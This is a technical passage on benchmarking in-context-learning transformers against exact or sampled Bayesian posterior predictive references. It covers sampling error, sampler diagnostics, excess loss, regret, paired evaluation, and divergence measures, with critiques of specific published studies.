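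Suppose two weights have a normal posterior with variance 1 each and a correlation of 0.9. The best approximation by independent normals has the right means but gives each weight a variance of only 0.19. If the output is the sum of the weights, its approximate variance is 0.38, while the true variance is 3.8. If the output is their difference, the approximate variance is still 0.38, but the true variance is 0.2. When a posterior has two separate peaks, a single normal typically fits only one of them.

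A network that does better than a variational approximation may therefore still be far from the exact posterior. The same is true of a network that does better than a Gaussian process with kernel parameters fixed at their best values, a common shortcut that ignores the remaining uncertainty about them.

### The effect of sampling error on squared loss

Even a perfect sampler gives a noisy reference. Let m be the exact posterior mean of the output at some input, V the posterior variance of the tasks' predictions there, and m̂ the average of S independent draws. Then m̂ is correct on average and has variance V/S. Its errors are unrelated to the outcome y once the context is fixed, so

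E(y − m̂)² = E(y − m)² + V/S

If f is the network's output, the same argument gives

E(f − m̂)² = (f − m)² + V/S

Sampling error therefore makes the reference's loss too high, which flatters the network, and at the same time exaggerates the disagreement between the two.

In the one-weight regression of the previous section, V is 0.2 at x = 1, so V/S is 0.002 with 100 draws. If the network's true gap is 0.001, its measured loss will be 0.001 lower than the reference's, and it will appear to beat the optimum. The measured squared disagreement will be 0.003. Averaging over more contexts reduces the noise in both measurements but not the bias. Reducing V/S to a hundredth of the gap requires 20,000 draws.

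A program can easily correct this bias by estimating V from the sample variance of the draws, then subtracting V/S from the disagreement and adding it to the loss difference. Averaging the two uncorrected figures also works because their errors cancel, giving (0.003 − 0.001)/2 = 0.001. With either method, the program should compute the reference prediction by averaging the tasks' mean outputs rather than simulated observations, which include fresh noise and in this example would raise the variance per draw from 0.2 to 0.45.

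Successive MCMC draws resemble each other and carry less information than independent ones. If ρₜ is the correlation between draws t steps apart, the *effective sample size* is

S_eff = S / (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + …)

and it takes the place of S in the formulas above. If each draw has a correlation of 0.9 with the next and the correlation decays geometrically, the denominator is 19, so 1,900 draws are worth 100 independent ones. The effective sample size differs from one quantity to another, and the relevant one here is that of the prediction.

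### The effect on log loss

For log loss, the estimated probability p̂(y) is correct on average, but its logarithm is not. Underestimating a probability costs more than overestimating it by the same amount saves. When S is large, the reference's expected loss rises by about

(1/2S) Σ V(y)/p(y) nats

where the sum runs over outcomes and V(y) is the posterior variance of the probability that a task gives to y. The measured KL divergence from the estimated reference to the network rises by about the same amount. For the coin with 5 ones in 32 tosses, the sum is 1/35, so 100 draws raise the loss by about 0.0002 bits. That is small, but it is 17 times the average divergence that Feder and Urbanke measured for their coin transformer. A sampled reference with 100 draws would be too coarse to evaluate such a network.

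The approximation can fail when an outcome depends on tasks that the draws may miss. In the rotation problem, the posterior probability that the mapping is not from the rotation family is 1/211 after three consistent pairs. A set of 100 draws has a 62% chance of containing only rotations. The estimated reference then assigns zero probability to every output except the one the rotation predicts, and its log loss is infinite if any other output occurs. Here the exact sum avoids the problem. Where no exact sum is available, the researcher needs enough draws to cover the unlikely tasks, or has to sample them separately and reweight.

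A related mistake is to average the log losses of the individual draws. The program has to average the probabilities first and then take the logarithm. In the coin example, the wrong order adds about 0.02 bits to the loss, and using more draws does not remove this error.

### Checking the sampler

The V/S formula assumes that the draws come from the posterior. A chain that has explored only part of it can look stable for a long time, so researchers run several chains from different starting points and compare them. The standard comparison is *R-hat*. Let W be the average variance within a chain and D the variance of the chains' means. For long chains,

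R-hat ≈ √((W + D)/W)

R-hat is close to 1 when the chains have explored the same distribution, and a common rule is to accept only values below 1.01. If two chains each have a variance of 0.2 but their means are 1.2 and 2.0, then D, the variance of the means, is 0.32 and R-hat is 1.61. An R-hat close to 1 doesn't prove that the sampler works, since all the chains may have missed the same region.

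With neural-network priors, R-hat should also be computed on predictions. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the function, so chains may differ in their weights even when they match on every output.

Synthetic data allow a stronger test, *simulation-based calibration*, which Talts and colleagues described in 2018. The researcher draws a task from the prior, generates a context from it and runs the sampler on that context. The researcher then chooses a quantity, such as the output at a fixed input, and counts how many posterior draws give a lower value than the true task does. Given the context, the true task is also a draw from the posterior, so it should be equally likely to have any rank among the draws. With 99 independent draws, each of the 100 possible counts should occur in about 1% of repetitions. Too many counts near 0 and 99 mean the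 draws are too tightly bunched, while too many in the middle mean they are too spread out.

A sampler that ignored the context and returned draws from the prior would also pass this test, so a second test is needed, such as running the same code on a problem with a known answer. In the one-weight regression, the draws should have mean 1.6 and variance 0.2. For a Gaussian process with two unknown kernel parameters, a sum over a grid of 200 × 200 values is feasible and usually accurate enough to serve as the known answer.

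### Half the error of a single draw

One posterior draw per context is enough when a researcher needs only the lowest achievable error, not the reference prediction for each context. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) used this shortcut where each task was a network with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, and each draw took on the order of 100 seconds on a graphics processor.

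Let g₀ be the true task's noiseless output at a new input and g₁ the output of a posterior draw. Given the context, g₀ and g₁ are independent and have the same distribution, with mean m and variance V. Therefore

E(g₀ − g₁)² = 2V and E(g₀ − m)² = V

The Bayes-optimal error is half the average squared difference between the true task and the draw. This follows from the V/S rule with S = 1, because a reference made from a single draw has error V + V. In the one-weight example, the average squared difference is 0.4, so the Bayes error is 0.2. Adding the noise variance of 0.25 gives a Bayes risk of 0.45 for observed outputs. Nguyen and Barbier report that 10 to 100 combinations of task, data set and draw were enough, with 10,000 to 100,000 test inputs for each, which take little compute.

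The identity holds for squared error when the test tasks come from the sampler's prior and the likelihood is correct. It doesn't hold for log loss, or for real data whose source doesn't follow the prior. The draw must also be independent of the true task given the context, which is easy to violate. Nguyen and Barbier expected chains with random starting points to take exponentially long in some cases, so they initialized each chain with the learnable part of the true network. They state that their simulations therefore do not test which parts are learnable, or whether the posterior concentrates around that solution.

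On synthetic data, the chain can start from the complete true task, which is a posterior draw, so it needs no warm-up. But if the chain barely moves, g₁ stays correlated with g₀. With a correlation of 0.5, half the squared difference is V/2, and the estimated optimum is better than any predictor can achieve. A reference prediction from such a chain would also use information that was not available to the network. One remedy is to run a second set of chains from random points and accept the result only if both sets agree.

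### Networks against samplers

Müller and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in 2021. They first tested their network on a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, for which the exact answer was available. On data sets of up to 2,000 examples, the network's log loss came close to the exact value, and closer with more training. They then made the kernel parameters unknown and compared the network with NUTS and with the best single setting of the parameters, on 1,000 data sets for each context length. The network had the lowest loss and was more than 200 times faster than the single-setting method and 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than NUTS.

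The third prior was over the weights of neural networks of two sizes. The smaller had 3 inputs and hidden layers of 5 units, and the larger had 8 inputs and hidden layers of 64 units. Each of the 100 test data sets had 100 examples in the context and 200 to predict. The trained network reached the same loss as variational inference about 1,000 times faster, and as NUTS about 10,000 times faster. These ratios exclude training time, and NUTS ran on a CPU while the other two methods ran on a GPU.

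Because the Bayes risk is the same for every method, the method with the lowest expected log loss is also the closest to the exact posterior predictive in KL divergence. The ranking is therefore sound even though the Bayes risk is unknown, but the remaining distance to the exact predictive is also unknown. An exact posterior predictive can't have a higher expected loss than the network, so the NUTS runs that did were not accurate references. Some of these runs were very short. Müller and colleagues describe a setting with 8 warm-up steps and 8 draws. For the neural-network prior they used one chain, so chains can't be compared.

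Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, compared the posteriors themselves. Their transformer takes a data set and turns random noise into draws of the hidden quantities, which a network that only predicts does not supply. They trained a separate model for each of 17 scenarios: seven generalised linear models, which extend linear regression; six factor analyses, which explain many variables by a few hidden ones; and four Gaussian mixtures, which divide data into clusters.

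For each of 50 synthetic and 17 real data sets, Reuter and colleagues compared 1,000 draws from each method with draws from the exact posterior or, where there was no formula for it, from NUTS. They ran one NUTS chain when the posterior had a single peak and three chains per peak otherwise. Their main measure was a *classifier two-sample test*, which measures how well a random forest can tell the two sets of draws apart. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random pair of draws, one from each set, in the right order. A score of 0.5 means the classifier can't distinguish the sets, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

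| Model and data | Transformer | Best variational method |
|---|---|---|
| Generalised linear, synthetic | 0.657 | 0.711 |
| Generalised linear, real | 0.648 | 0.664 |
| Factor analysis, synthetic | 0.568 | 0.987 |
| Factor analysis, real | 0.751 | 0.902 |
| Gaussian mixture, synthetic | 0.825 | 0.985 |
| Gaussian mixture, real | 0.881 | 0.957 |

The transformer was closer to the reference in every row, but only the score for synthetic factor analysis is near 0.5. On the mixtures, the classifier could usually distinguish the transformer's draws from the reference draws. Some of that difference may come from errors in the reference, since these posteriors have several peaks and are hard for NUTS to sample too. Scoring two independent NUTS runs against each other would show how much.

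Reuter and colleagues also used two distances between sets of draws. *Maximum mean discrepancy* compares the average similarity of draws within each set with the similarity across sets, and it gave the same best method as the classifier. The *Wasserstein distance* measures how far the draws in one set have to move to match the other. On real factor-analysis data it reversed the order, favoring the best variational method (0.251) over the transformer (0.583). Reuter and colleagues suspect numerical problems in computing it. With 20 or 50 hidden quantities, the measures no longer showed an advantage for the transformer, possibly because they all become less informative in high dimensions.

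### When only a bound is available

For some priors, even sampling cannot estimate the ideal prediction. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained networks on the outputs of random computer programs. The ideal predictor for such data is Solomonoff induction, which averages over all programs and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can carry it out exactly, and the researchers could compute only an upper bound on its log loss. For data from a simpler source, variable-order Markov chains, context tree weighting gave an exact reference, and the largest transformer matched it.

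The bound holds because a mixture gives a sequence at least as much probability as any one of its components contributes. If a program with prior probability w prints the sequence, the ideal predictor's total loss on it is at most −log w. Grau-Moya and colleagues knew the program that generated each sequence. They tightened the bound by removing instructions that cancelled each other or had no effect on the output, which often shortened the program by a third. They call the resulting bound rather loose, and every network they trained had a lower loss.

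Grau-Moya and colleagues consider this a non-trivial result, because the bound uses the true program, which the networks never receive. But a network can beat the bound and still be far from the optimum. The bound uses the probability of one program per sequence, while the ideal predictor sums the probabilities of all the programs that print it. If 1,000 equally probable programs print the same sequence, the optimum is about 10 bits below the bound. If the bound is 50 bits and a network's loss is 40, the optimum could be 39 bits or 15, and the loss is a tighter upper bound on it than the original 50. A loss above the bound would have been more informative, because the network's gap to the optimum would be at least the difference between its loss and the bound.

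Showing that a network is close to optimal requires a lower bound on the optimal loss. The loss of a predictor that is told the task is always such a bound, so regret is an upper bound on the network's gap to the Bayes-optimal loss. The lower bound doesn't help for the program data, because the program determines the whole output and the informed predictor has zero loss.

Even a tight pair of bounds would limit only the average gap. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove that a predictor whose total log loss is within η of the optimum can have an extra squared error of order η/w on a task with prior probability w, although the average over tasks from the prior is only of order η. Their construction assigns probability 1/2 to each binary symbol after a rare opening sequence. If that sequence has a probability of one in a million, doing this for the next 1,000 symbols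 adds at most 0.001 bits to the average log loss.

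## Excess squared error and predictive likelihood

A researcher who has a reference prediction for every context can score the network and the reference on the same outcomes, then subtract the reference's average loss from the network's. The opening section split the expected loss for a single context into an unavoidable part and a part due to the network. Measuring these parts requires one more assumption about where the test tasks come from.

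### The step that uses the prior

For squared error, averaging the earlier split over contexts gives

E(y − f)² = E[Var(y | c)] + E(m − f)²

where m is the mean of the posterior predictive for the context c, f the network's output and y the next observation. The cross term 2(y − m)(m − f) drops out only if y − m averages to zero after each context. Drawing the test tasks from the stated prior ensures this, because the outcomes then follow the posterior predictive.

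For log loss, let r(y | c) be the distribution of outcomes that follow c in the test data, p the posterior predictive and q the network's prediction. The network's expected loss minus the reference's is

Σ r(y | c) log [p(y | c) / q(y | c)] = KL(r ‖ q) − KL(r ‖ p)

where KL(r ‖ q) is the KL divergence from r to q. If the test tasks come from the stated prior, r equals p and the last divergence is zero. Averaged over contexts, the network's expected log loss is then the reference's plus E[KL(p ‖ q)], as in the opening section.

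Under these conditions the gap can't be negative, because it is an average of squares or of divergences. If the test tasks come from any other distribution, this is no longer guaranteed. The difference in log loss is then the network's distance from r minus the reference's distance from r, so the network has the lower loss wherever it is closer to r.

Holding a task parameter fixed can make a network score better than the Bayesian reference. Suppose a network ignores its context and always predicts heads with probability 1/2. After two tosses, the reference, which assumes a uniform prior over coin biases, predicts heads with probability 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. When coins are drawn from that prior, these three predictions are equally common, and the network's expected log loss is 0.126 bits higher than the reference's. When every coin is fair, the network is exactly right, while the reference predicts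 1/4 or 3/4 half the time, so the network's expected log loss is 0.104 bits lower.

Feder and Urbanke observed the same thing in a transformer trained on an equal mixture of three families of Markov chains. Over the first four predictions, its total loss was higher than the reference's by 0.105 ± 0.014 bits on one family and 0.023 ± 0.011 bits on another, but lower by 0.027 ± 0.009 bits on the third (± one standard error). The average excess over the three families was 0.034 bits, which is positive, as the identity requires.

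### Gap to Bayes and regret

Regret compares a predictor with one that is given the task, so it includes loss that no learner can avoid. For coins with uniformly distributed biases, a predictor given each coin's bias has an expected loss of 0.721 bits per toss. A network might make the best possible predictions from only the latest eight tosses.

| Tosses seen | Reference loss (bits) | Network loss | Reference regret | Network regret | Gap to Bayes |
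|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.874 | 0.874 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.787 | 0.787 | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0 |
| 32 | 0.742 | 0.787 | 0.020 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| 128 | 0.727 | 0.787 | 0.005 | 0.066 | 0.061 |

Up to eight tosses, all of the network's regret comes from not knowing the bias, and the reference has the same regret. After that, the network's regret stays at 0.066 bits, but by 128 tosses nearly all of it comes from the network's deviation from the reference. The regret curve alone doesn't distinguish these two sources.

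Regret can also be divided more finely by using a reference predictor that is told part of the task. In Feder and Urbanke's hidden-pair problem, a reference that knows the code linking symbols to pairs, but not the transition probabilities, loses 27.5 fewer bits over 1,024 predictions than the ordinary reference. This difference is the unavoidable loss from having to discover the code. The two-layer transformers lost 105 and 108 bits more than the ordinary reference, while the eight-layer ones lost 8 to 10 bits more.

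### Why raw loss curves flatter a network

After 128 tosses, the eight-toss network's loss is 0.787 bits and the reference's is 0.727. The coin's randomness accounts for 0.721 bits of each, and the network's remaining loss is twelve times the reference's. On a chart of total loss that starts at zero, the two curves still look almost the same. Noisier tasks bring the curves of good and poor predictors closer together.

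Subtracting the reference's loss removes the noise, but the resulting gap still needs a scale. The choice of scale matters a great deal, as the same network shows:

| Scale for the gap | After 32 tosses | After 128 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes risk | 6% | 8% |
| Reference's regret | 223% | 1,105% |
| Gap of a predictor that always answers one half | 18% | 22% |

Dividing the gap by the Bayes risk makes the same gap look smaller on noisier tasks, because the Bayes risk includes the noise. The ratio also fails for log loss on continuous outcomes, because the expected log loss depends on the units of measurement and can be zero or negative.

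The reference's regret contains no noise. Its counterpart under squared error is the posterior variance of the noiseless output, which equals the predictive variance minus the noise variance. When the network's excess squared error is divided by this posterior variance, a ratio of 100% means that the excess is as large as the reference's remaining uncertainty. The ratio is a harsh measure in long contexts, because the posterior variance shrinks towards zero and any constant excess eventually exceeds it.

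Dividing the network's excess error by that of a trivial predictor gives the fraction of the possible improvement that the network has missed. *Spatial Induction Heads* (Kazemian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) subtracts this fraction from 1 to score how well a simple readout from each layer of a transformer recovers the Bayesian prediction. Its trivial predictor gives every outcome the same probability. A worse trivial predictor would raise every score, so a score of 99% is hard to interpret without knowing which trivial predictor was used.

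### Wakayama and Suzuki's split of the risk

Wakayama and Suzuki base a theory of in-context learning on the squared-error identity. They measure error against the noiseless output, so the risk excludes the noise variance and equals the gap plus the posterior variance, both averaged over context lengths. Training can reduce only the gap, because the posterior variance depends on the task and the number of examples in the context, not on the network.

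For a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention, they prove an upper bound on the gap. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, and for sufficiently smooth Bayesian predictors, it is

h^(−2α/d) + h/(pN) + 1/N

Here N is the number of training prompts, p the number of examples in each, h the number of features the network extracts from an example, d the number of values in an example, and α a measure of how smoothly the Bayesian prediction varies with the context. More features reduce the first term but require more training data to keep the second small.

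Wakayama and Suzuki's experiment used an ordinary transformer and an equal mixture of two kinds of regression with five inputs. In one, the output was a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights centred on 3. In the other, the inputs first passed through the function tanh, which flattens large values, and the weights were centred on −3. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. Both kinds have conjugate priors, so formulas give the exact reference. The gap on 1,000 new prompts generally fell as N or p grew. A curve with the joint form of the bound explained 91% of the variation in the gap, while a curve in N alone explained 3% and a curve in p alone explained 2%. Wakayama and Suzuki take this as support for the general form of the bound but not for its exponents.

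With 12.8 million training prompts of 15 examples, the gap was below 0.01. This is under 0.03% of the error of a predictor that always answers zero, which is about 35. However, the posterior variance in the linear family after 15 examples is only about 0.006, so the published limit doesn't rule out a gap larger than that variance.

### Accuracy when the optimum is below 100%

Suppose a coin gives a one with probability 0.6 and a predictor has to name the next outcome. The best possible accuracy is 60%. Two networks that assign a one probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 both name "one" every time, so both reach 60%, as does the reference. Their log losses exceed the reference's by 0.024 and 1.70 bits, respectively.

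Kazemian and colleagues trained transformers on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all update at once according to their neighbours' states. In their random version, each sequence has a new hidden table of probabilities, and the network continues the grid by sampling each cell from its own prediction. On a one-dimensional grid with two states, two types of transformer matched the true continuation in 54.96% and 54.88% of cells. The Bayesian reference, sampled in the same way, matched 54.85%. Guessing gives 50%, so even optimal prediction improves on it by less than five percentage points. The transformers' slightly higher scores could be due to chance, because their continuations and the reference's were both sampled randomly.

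With three states, guessing is 33.3% accurate and the reference is 34.75% accurate, a difference of only 1.4 points. The two transformers scored 34.76% and 34.75%, but the more accurate one had a KL divergence from the reference of 0.0026 nats, more than six times the other's 0.0004.

### Paired evaluation

Some test sequences are harder to predict than others. If the network and the reference predict different sequences, this variation enters both averages separately. If they predict the same ones, most of it cancels in the difference. Let the two predictors' losses on a sequence have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation ρ. With N sequences, the standard error of the difference between their average losses is

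√((s₁² + s₂²)/N) for separate test sets

√((s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂)/N) for a shared test set

When the standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − ρ).

Feder and Urbanke take the difference between the network's regret and the reference's within each sequence before averaging, which greatly reduces the standard error. In one test on 256 sequences, the reference's regret after 1,024 symbols was 0.579 bits, with a standard error of 0.040. A network that predicts almost the same thing will have a similar standard error, so separate test sets would give the difference a standard error of about 0.056 bits. Pairing reduced it to 0.0013. Matching that without pairing would have required about 1,900 times as many sequences, or nearly half a million. The measured difference was 0.0016 bits, so even the paired test couldn't distinguish it from zero.

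In these formulas, N is the number of sequences, not symbols. All the predictions in a sequence concern the same task, so treating them as independent would make the standard error too small. The standard error does not include variation between training runs. On the hidden-pair problem, two four-layer transformers with the same settings but different random seeds had gaps of 0.071 and 0.037 bits, each with a standard error of 0.001 or less.

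The log-loss identity allows an even more precise estimate. A program can compute the KL divergence from the reference to the network, which averages over all possible outcomes, instead of scoring only the observed outcome. For uniform-prior coins, Feder and Urbanke's paired difference in total loss over 256 predictions was −0.0002 ± 0.0014 bits. Their average KL divergence, multiplied by 256, gives 0.0031 ± 0.0001 bits. The two estimates differ by a little over two standard errors, which could be due to chance, but only the second is clearly above zero. The KL divergence can replace the loss difference only when the test tasks come from the stated prior.

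### Results at each context length

A test limited to eight tosses would show a perfect match between the eight-toss network and the reference. An average over all lengths up to 128 would show a gap but not the context length at which it begins. Researchers therefore report a separate result for each length.

Another drawback of averaging squared errors is that the large errors in short contexts dominate the mean. Wakayama and Suzuki ran a harder test with three regression families. At the lowest noise level, the transformer's error after one example was 19.15 and the reference's was 18.03. After five examples, the errors were 0.156 and 0.109. The gap shrank from 1.12 to 0.05 but grew from 6% to 43% of the reference's error. The absolute errors in this test are puzzling. A predictor that knows the family supposedly had an error of 0.013 after five examples, but with five weights of variance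 1 and so little noise, the linear family alone should leave an error of roughly 0.3.

The gap can also be largest after an intermediate number of symbols. On the hidden-pair problem, Feder and Urbanke's eight-layer transformers had a gap of 0.022 to 0.025 bits after 256 symbols and about 0.002 after 1,024. They suggest that the Bayesian prediction is easiest to imitate after few symbols, when it stays close to the prior's prediction, and after many, when it approaches the observed frequencies. In between, the network has to weigh many codes that are still plausible.

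Benchmarks should also report results separately for sequences longer than those used in training, since any failure there may come from difficulty with long inputs rather than with inference. *Universal priors* (2026) trains transformers on sequences of 512 observations, marks that length on its regret curves, and continues the curves past it.

### How many extra examples a network needs

A gap in bits or squared units is hard to translate into practical terms. Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, ask instead how many more examples a transformer needs than the Bayesian reference to reach the same error.

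Each of Joo and Klabjan's tasks is a curve made of sine and cosine waves with random weights, observed with noise. The number of frequencies, between 1 and 10, is also hidden, so the reference predictor runs a ridge regression for each possible number and averages the ten predictions, weighted by posterior probability. They trained a separate transformer for each of nine combinations of noise variance and weight variance, with up to 50 examples per prompt, and tested it with up to 100. For a range of target errors that the transformer could reach, they divided the number of examples it needed by the number the reference predictor needed.

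For easy targets, which took the transformer 19 examples or fewer on average, the ratio was at most about 1.1. It rose to about 1.2 for harder targets and 1.45 for the hardest. Over the same range, the squared distance between the transformer and the reference stopped falling after the first few examples, while the reference's error continued to fall.

A constant gap is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the posterior variance after t examples is 1/t and the network's error is always 0.002 higher. To reach an error of 0.1, the reference needs 10 examples and the network needs 11. For an error of 0.01 they need 100 and 125. For 0.004 they need 250 and 500, and the network never reaches 0.002 however many examples it sees.

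Joo and Klabjan argue that the decline is intrinsic to in-context learning. Their proof assumes that the gap stays above some positive value in all sufficiently long contexts, which is the point in dispute. They do have evidence for this assumption, since larger models and training prompts of 100 or 200 examples narrowed the gap but didn't make it disappear as the context grew. But for targets that took about 50 examples, the training length, the ratio was at most about 1.2. The rise to 1.45 came mostly in contexts longer than any the transformer had trained on.

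Their reference may also be slightly too weak. They divide each curve by the square root of its number of weights, but their printed ridge formula has no matching factor in its penalty. If their code also omits it, the true ratios are somewhat higher.

Feder and Urbanke made a similar measurement within the training length and found no decline. They used pairs of Markov chains with a known code, and recorded the first of 26 context lengths at which regret fell to 0.5, 0.2 or 0.1 bits. Across four settings and three targets, the transformer and the reference needed the same length in six of the twelve cases. In the other six, the transformer needed the next length on the grid, which is about 1.2 times as long. Three of those six were at the easiest target and two at the hardest. The grid is too coarse to show smaller differences, and Feder and Urbanke warn that where two close curves are nearly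 flat, they can cross a target at quite different lengths. The same warning applies to Joo and Klabjan's hardest targets, where the error falls slowly and a small difference in loss can correspond to many examples.

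## Agreement between the network's predictions and the reference

*Prediction agreement* compares the network's output with the reference's on the same contexts, without using the observed outcomes that a loss requires. When the test tasks come from the stated prior, the average disagreement, suitably measured, equals the excess loss of the previous section. Agreement gives information that the excess loss doesn't when the tasks come from a different source or when a researcher wants to examine individual contexts.

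Suppose the reference for coins with uniformly distributed biases is tested on fair coins. After two tails, it predicts heads with probability 1/4. A network that predicted 3/4 would be far from the reference but have the same expected log loss, because heads and tails are equally likely. Even when the coins are drawn from the prior, two networks can have the same gap to Bayes although one always overestimates the probability of heads by 0.02 and the other always underestimates it by 0.02.

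Researchers can also measure agreement without observed outcomes. They can therefore compare both predictors on an invented context, even one that no task in the prior would plausibly have produced.

### Measures for probabilities

Write p(y) for the reference's probability of outcome y and q(y) for the network's. The KL divergence used so far, KL(p ‖ q), is large when the network nearly rules out something the reference considers possible. The reverse direction swaps the two distributions:

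KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y)/p(y)]

It is large when the network gives probability to something the reference nearly rules out. Total variation, ½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)|, is also the largest difference between the two predictors' probabilities for any event, and lies between 0 and 1. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* compares both distributions with their average, a = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ KL(p ‖ a) + ½ KL(q ‖ a)

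The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* between the network's predicted distribution and the reference distribution is symmetric and never exceeds one bit. The *entropy difference* is the gap between the two distributions' entropies, so it compares only how uncertain they are.

| Reference | Network | Total variation | KL(p ‖ q), bits | KL(q ‖ p), bits | JS, bits | Entropy difference, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
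| 0.176, 0.824 | 0.156, 0.844 | 0.020 | 0.0022 | 0.0021 | 0.0005 | 0.047 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.54 | 2.54 | 0.53 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0145 | infinite | 0.005 | 0.071 |
| 0.495, 0.495, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.01 | infinite | 0.0145 | 0.005 | 0.071 |

The first row shows the coin with 5 ones in 32 tosses and a network that predicts the raw frequency. In the second row, the network swaps the two outcomes' probabilities. The reference and the network's prediction then both have an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the entropy difference is zero even though the distributions are very different.

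The last two rows differ only in which predictor rules out the third outcome. Most networks compute probabilities with the softmax function, which never returns exactly zero. Their KL(q ‖ p) is therefore infinite whenever the reference excludes an outcome, however little probability the network gives it. If a program skips the excluded outcomes to avoid the infinity, its result is no longer a divergence. In the third row the result would be −0.014 bits, but a divergence can't be negative. KL(p ‖ q) stays finite with a softmax network.

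Total variation and JS are always finite, but they barely reflect errors in the probabilities of rare events. If the reference gives an outcome a probability of one in a thousand and the network gives it one in a million, total variation is about 0.001, and it is the same if the two probabilities are swapped. KL(p ‖ q) is 0.0085 bits in the first case and 0.0014 bits in the second. It is higher in the first case because the network gives almost no probability to an outcome that happens one time in a thousand.

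If the network predicts a continuous outcome by assigning probabilities to bins, its density is flat within each bin, while the reference density varies. For a normal reference with standard deviation s and bins of width h, even a network with perfect bin probabilities has a total variation distance of about 0.1 h/s from the exact density. Integrating the reference density over each bin and comparing the resulting probabilities with the network's removes this error.

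### Implied regression weights

For a network that outputs one number, the natural measure of agreement is the squared prediction difference, (f − m)², where f is the network's output and m is the reference mean. It measures only error in the mean, not in any other property of the distribution.

In linear regression, a researcher can learn more by estimating the weights implied by the network's predictions. The researcher holds the context fixed, queries the network at many inputs x′ and finds the weight vector ŵ for which ŵᵀx′ best fits the predictions. Panwar and colleagues credit this method to Akyürek and colleagues' 2022 work on linear models. With D weights, D queries in general position always give a perfect fit, even if the network's function isn't linear. With more than D queries, nonlinearity shows up as a residual, which should be reported along with the weights.

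If the network is linear and the queries are standard normal, the average squared difference between the network's predictions and the reference's equals the squared distance between their weights. Comparing the weights then adds no information about the total error, but it shows which weights are wrong. For other query distributions, it also reveals errors in directions where the queries vary little.

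Panwar and colleagues used both measures on the two-family regression described earlier, in which the first of ten weights is 3 or −3. They trained a 12-layer transformer for 500,000 steps on equal numbers of both families, with prompts of up to 10 or 20 examples. They then compared its errors on each family with those of the exact mixture and of two references that each assume a single family.

Before any examples, the expected squared error on a task from the first family is 9 for the reference that assumes that family, 18 for the mixture and 45 for the reference that assumes the other family. The transformer's errors followed the mixture's throughout. After ten examples, the errors of the transformer, the mixture and the correct single-family reference were essentially zero, while the error of the wrong single-family reference had kept rising. Ten noiseless examples determine all ten weights,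 so ordinary least squares is also exact from that point. The transformer and least squares differ only on shorter prompts, where the transformer's errors were clearly lower.

The implied weights show how the network handled the choice between families. With no examples, the first implied weight was about 0, the average of 3 and −3, and it moved towards the correct value as the prompt included more examples. In a second model, trained with the first family twice as common, this weight started at about 1, the weighted average 3 × 2/3 − 3 × 1/3.

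Panwar and colleagues also built prompts in which the first coordinate of every input was zero. These examples contain no information about the first weight, so the exact prediction should not shift towards either family. The first implied weight stayed near 0 at every prompt length, and near 1 in the model with unequal families. Random prompts from the training distribution would almost never contain such inputs, and a network that became more confident with every example, regardless of its content, would fail the test. This makes it a stronger test than another average over ordinary prompts.

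Panwar and colleagues show the match as curves and give no numerical distance, so "almost exactly" means as close as a reader can see on a plot. Squared-error training also limits the evidence, because it rewards the network for predicting the mean. An implied first weight of 0 is the correct mean, but no task has that weight. If the query has a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, the output is always 3 or −3, and we can't tell from the network's answer of 0 whether it represents those two possibilities.

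The same approach works for other families of functions if the researcher knows what to solve for. Panwar and colleagues trained a transformer on sums of sine and cosine waves and recovered its implied frequencies by applying a Fourier transform to its answers. When the examples came from a function with four frequencies, all ten possible frequencies had similar strength after two examples, but those above the fourth had almost vanished after 21. The exact predictor's frequencies changed in the same way.

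A small distance between the network's predictions and the reference can be misleading when the context is short. In regressions with sparse weights or weights of ±1, Panwar and colleagues found that the transformer's implied weights were close to those from least squares when there were few examples. They suggest that this was because both sets of weights were near zero, the prior mean. A useful check is to compare the network's distance from the reference with that of a predictor that always returns the prior mean.

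### Equal averages and different predictions

Averaging predictions across contexts before comparing them can hide any amount of disagreement. Suppose the reference's predicted standard deviation is 0.8 in half of the contexts and 1.2 in the other half, and a network always predicts 1.0. The average standard deviations are identical, but the network is off by 0.2 in every context.

In *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on regression tasks with eight weights and a noise level that varied from task to task, usually around 1. The network output a mean and a standard deviation, and a formula gave the exact reference value of each. On new tasks from the same distribution, the network's average predicted uncertainty closely followed the reference's as the number of examples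 grew.

Liu and colleagues point out that this match does not show that the individual predictions are similar. They therefore also computed the absolute difference between the two standard deviations in each context and averaged the negative log of that difference, so higher scores meant closer agreement. The transformers also agreed with the reference on this measure, and the one trained on 65,536 tasks agreed more closely than the one trained on 4,096.

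A weakness of the score is that a few contexts in which the network's prediction and the reference happen to coincide can raise it a great deal. For example, differences of 0.1 and 0.1 in two contexts score 2.3 (with natural logarithms), while differences of 0.001 and 0.2 score 4.3, although the average difference is about the same. The median and the largest differences would be easier to interpret.

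The reference also needs checking, because the formula that Liu and colleagues print counts one more output than the context contains. This makes the reference standard deviation 1.3% too low before the first example and 0.4% too low after 99. If their code has the same error, even a perfect network would disagree slightly with the reference.

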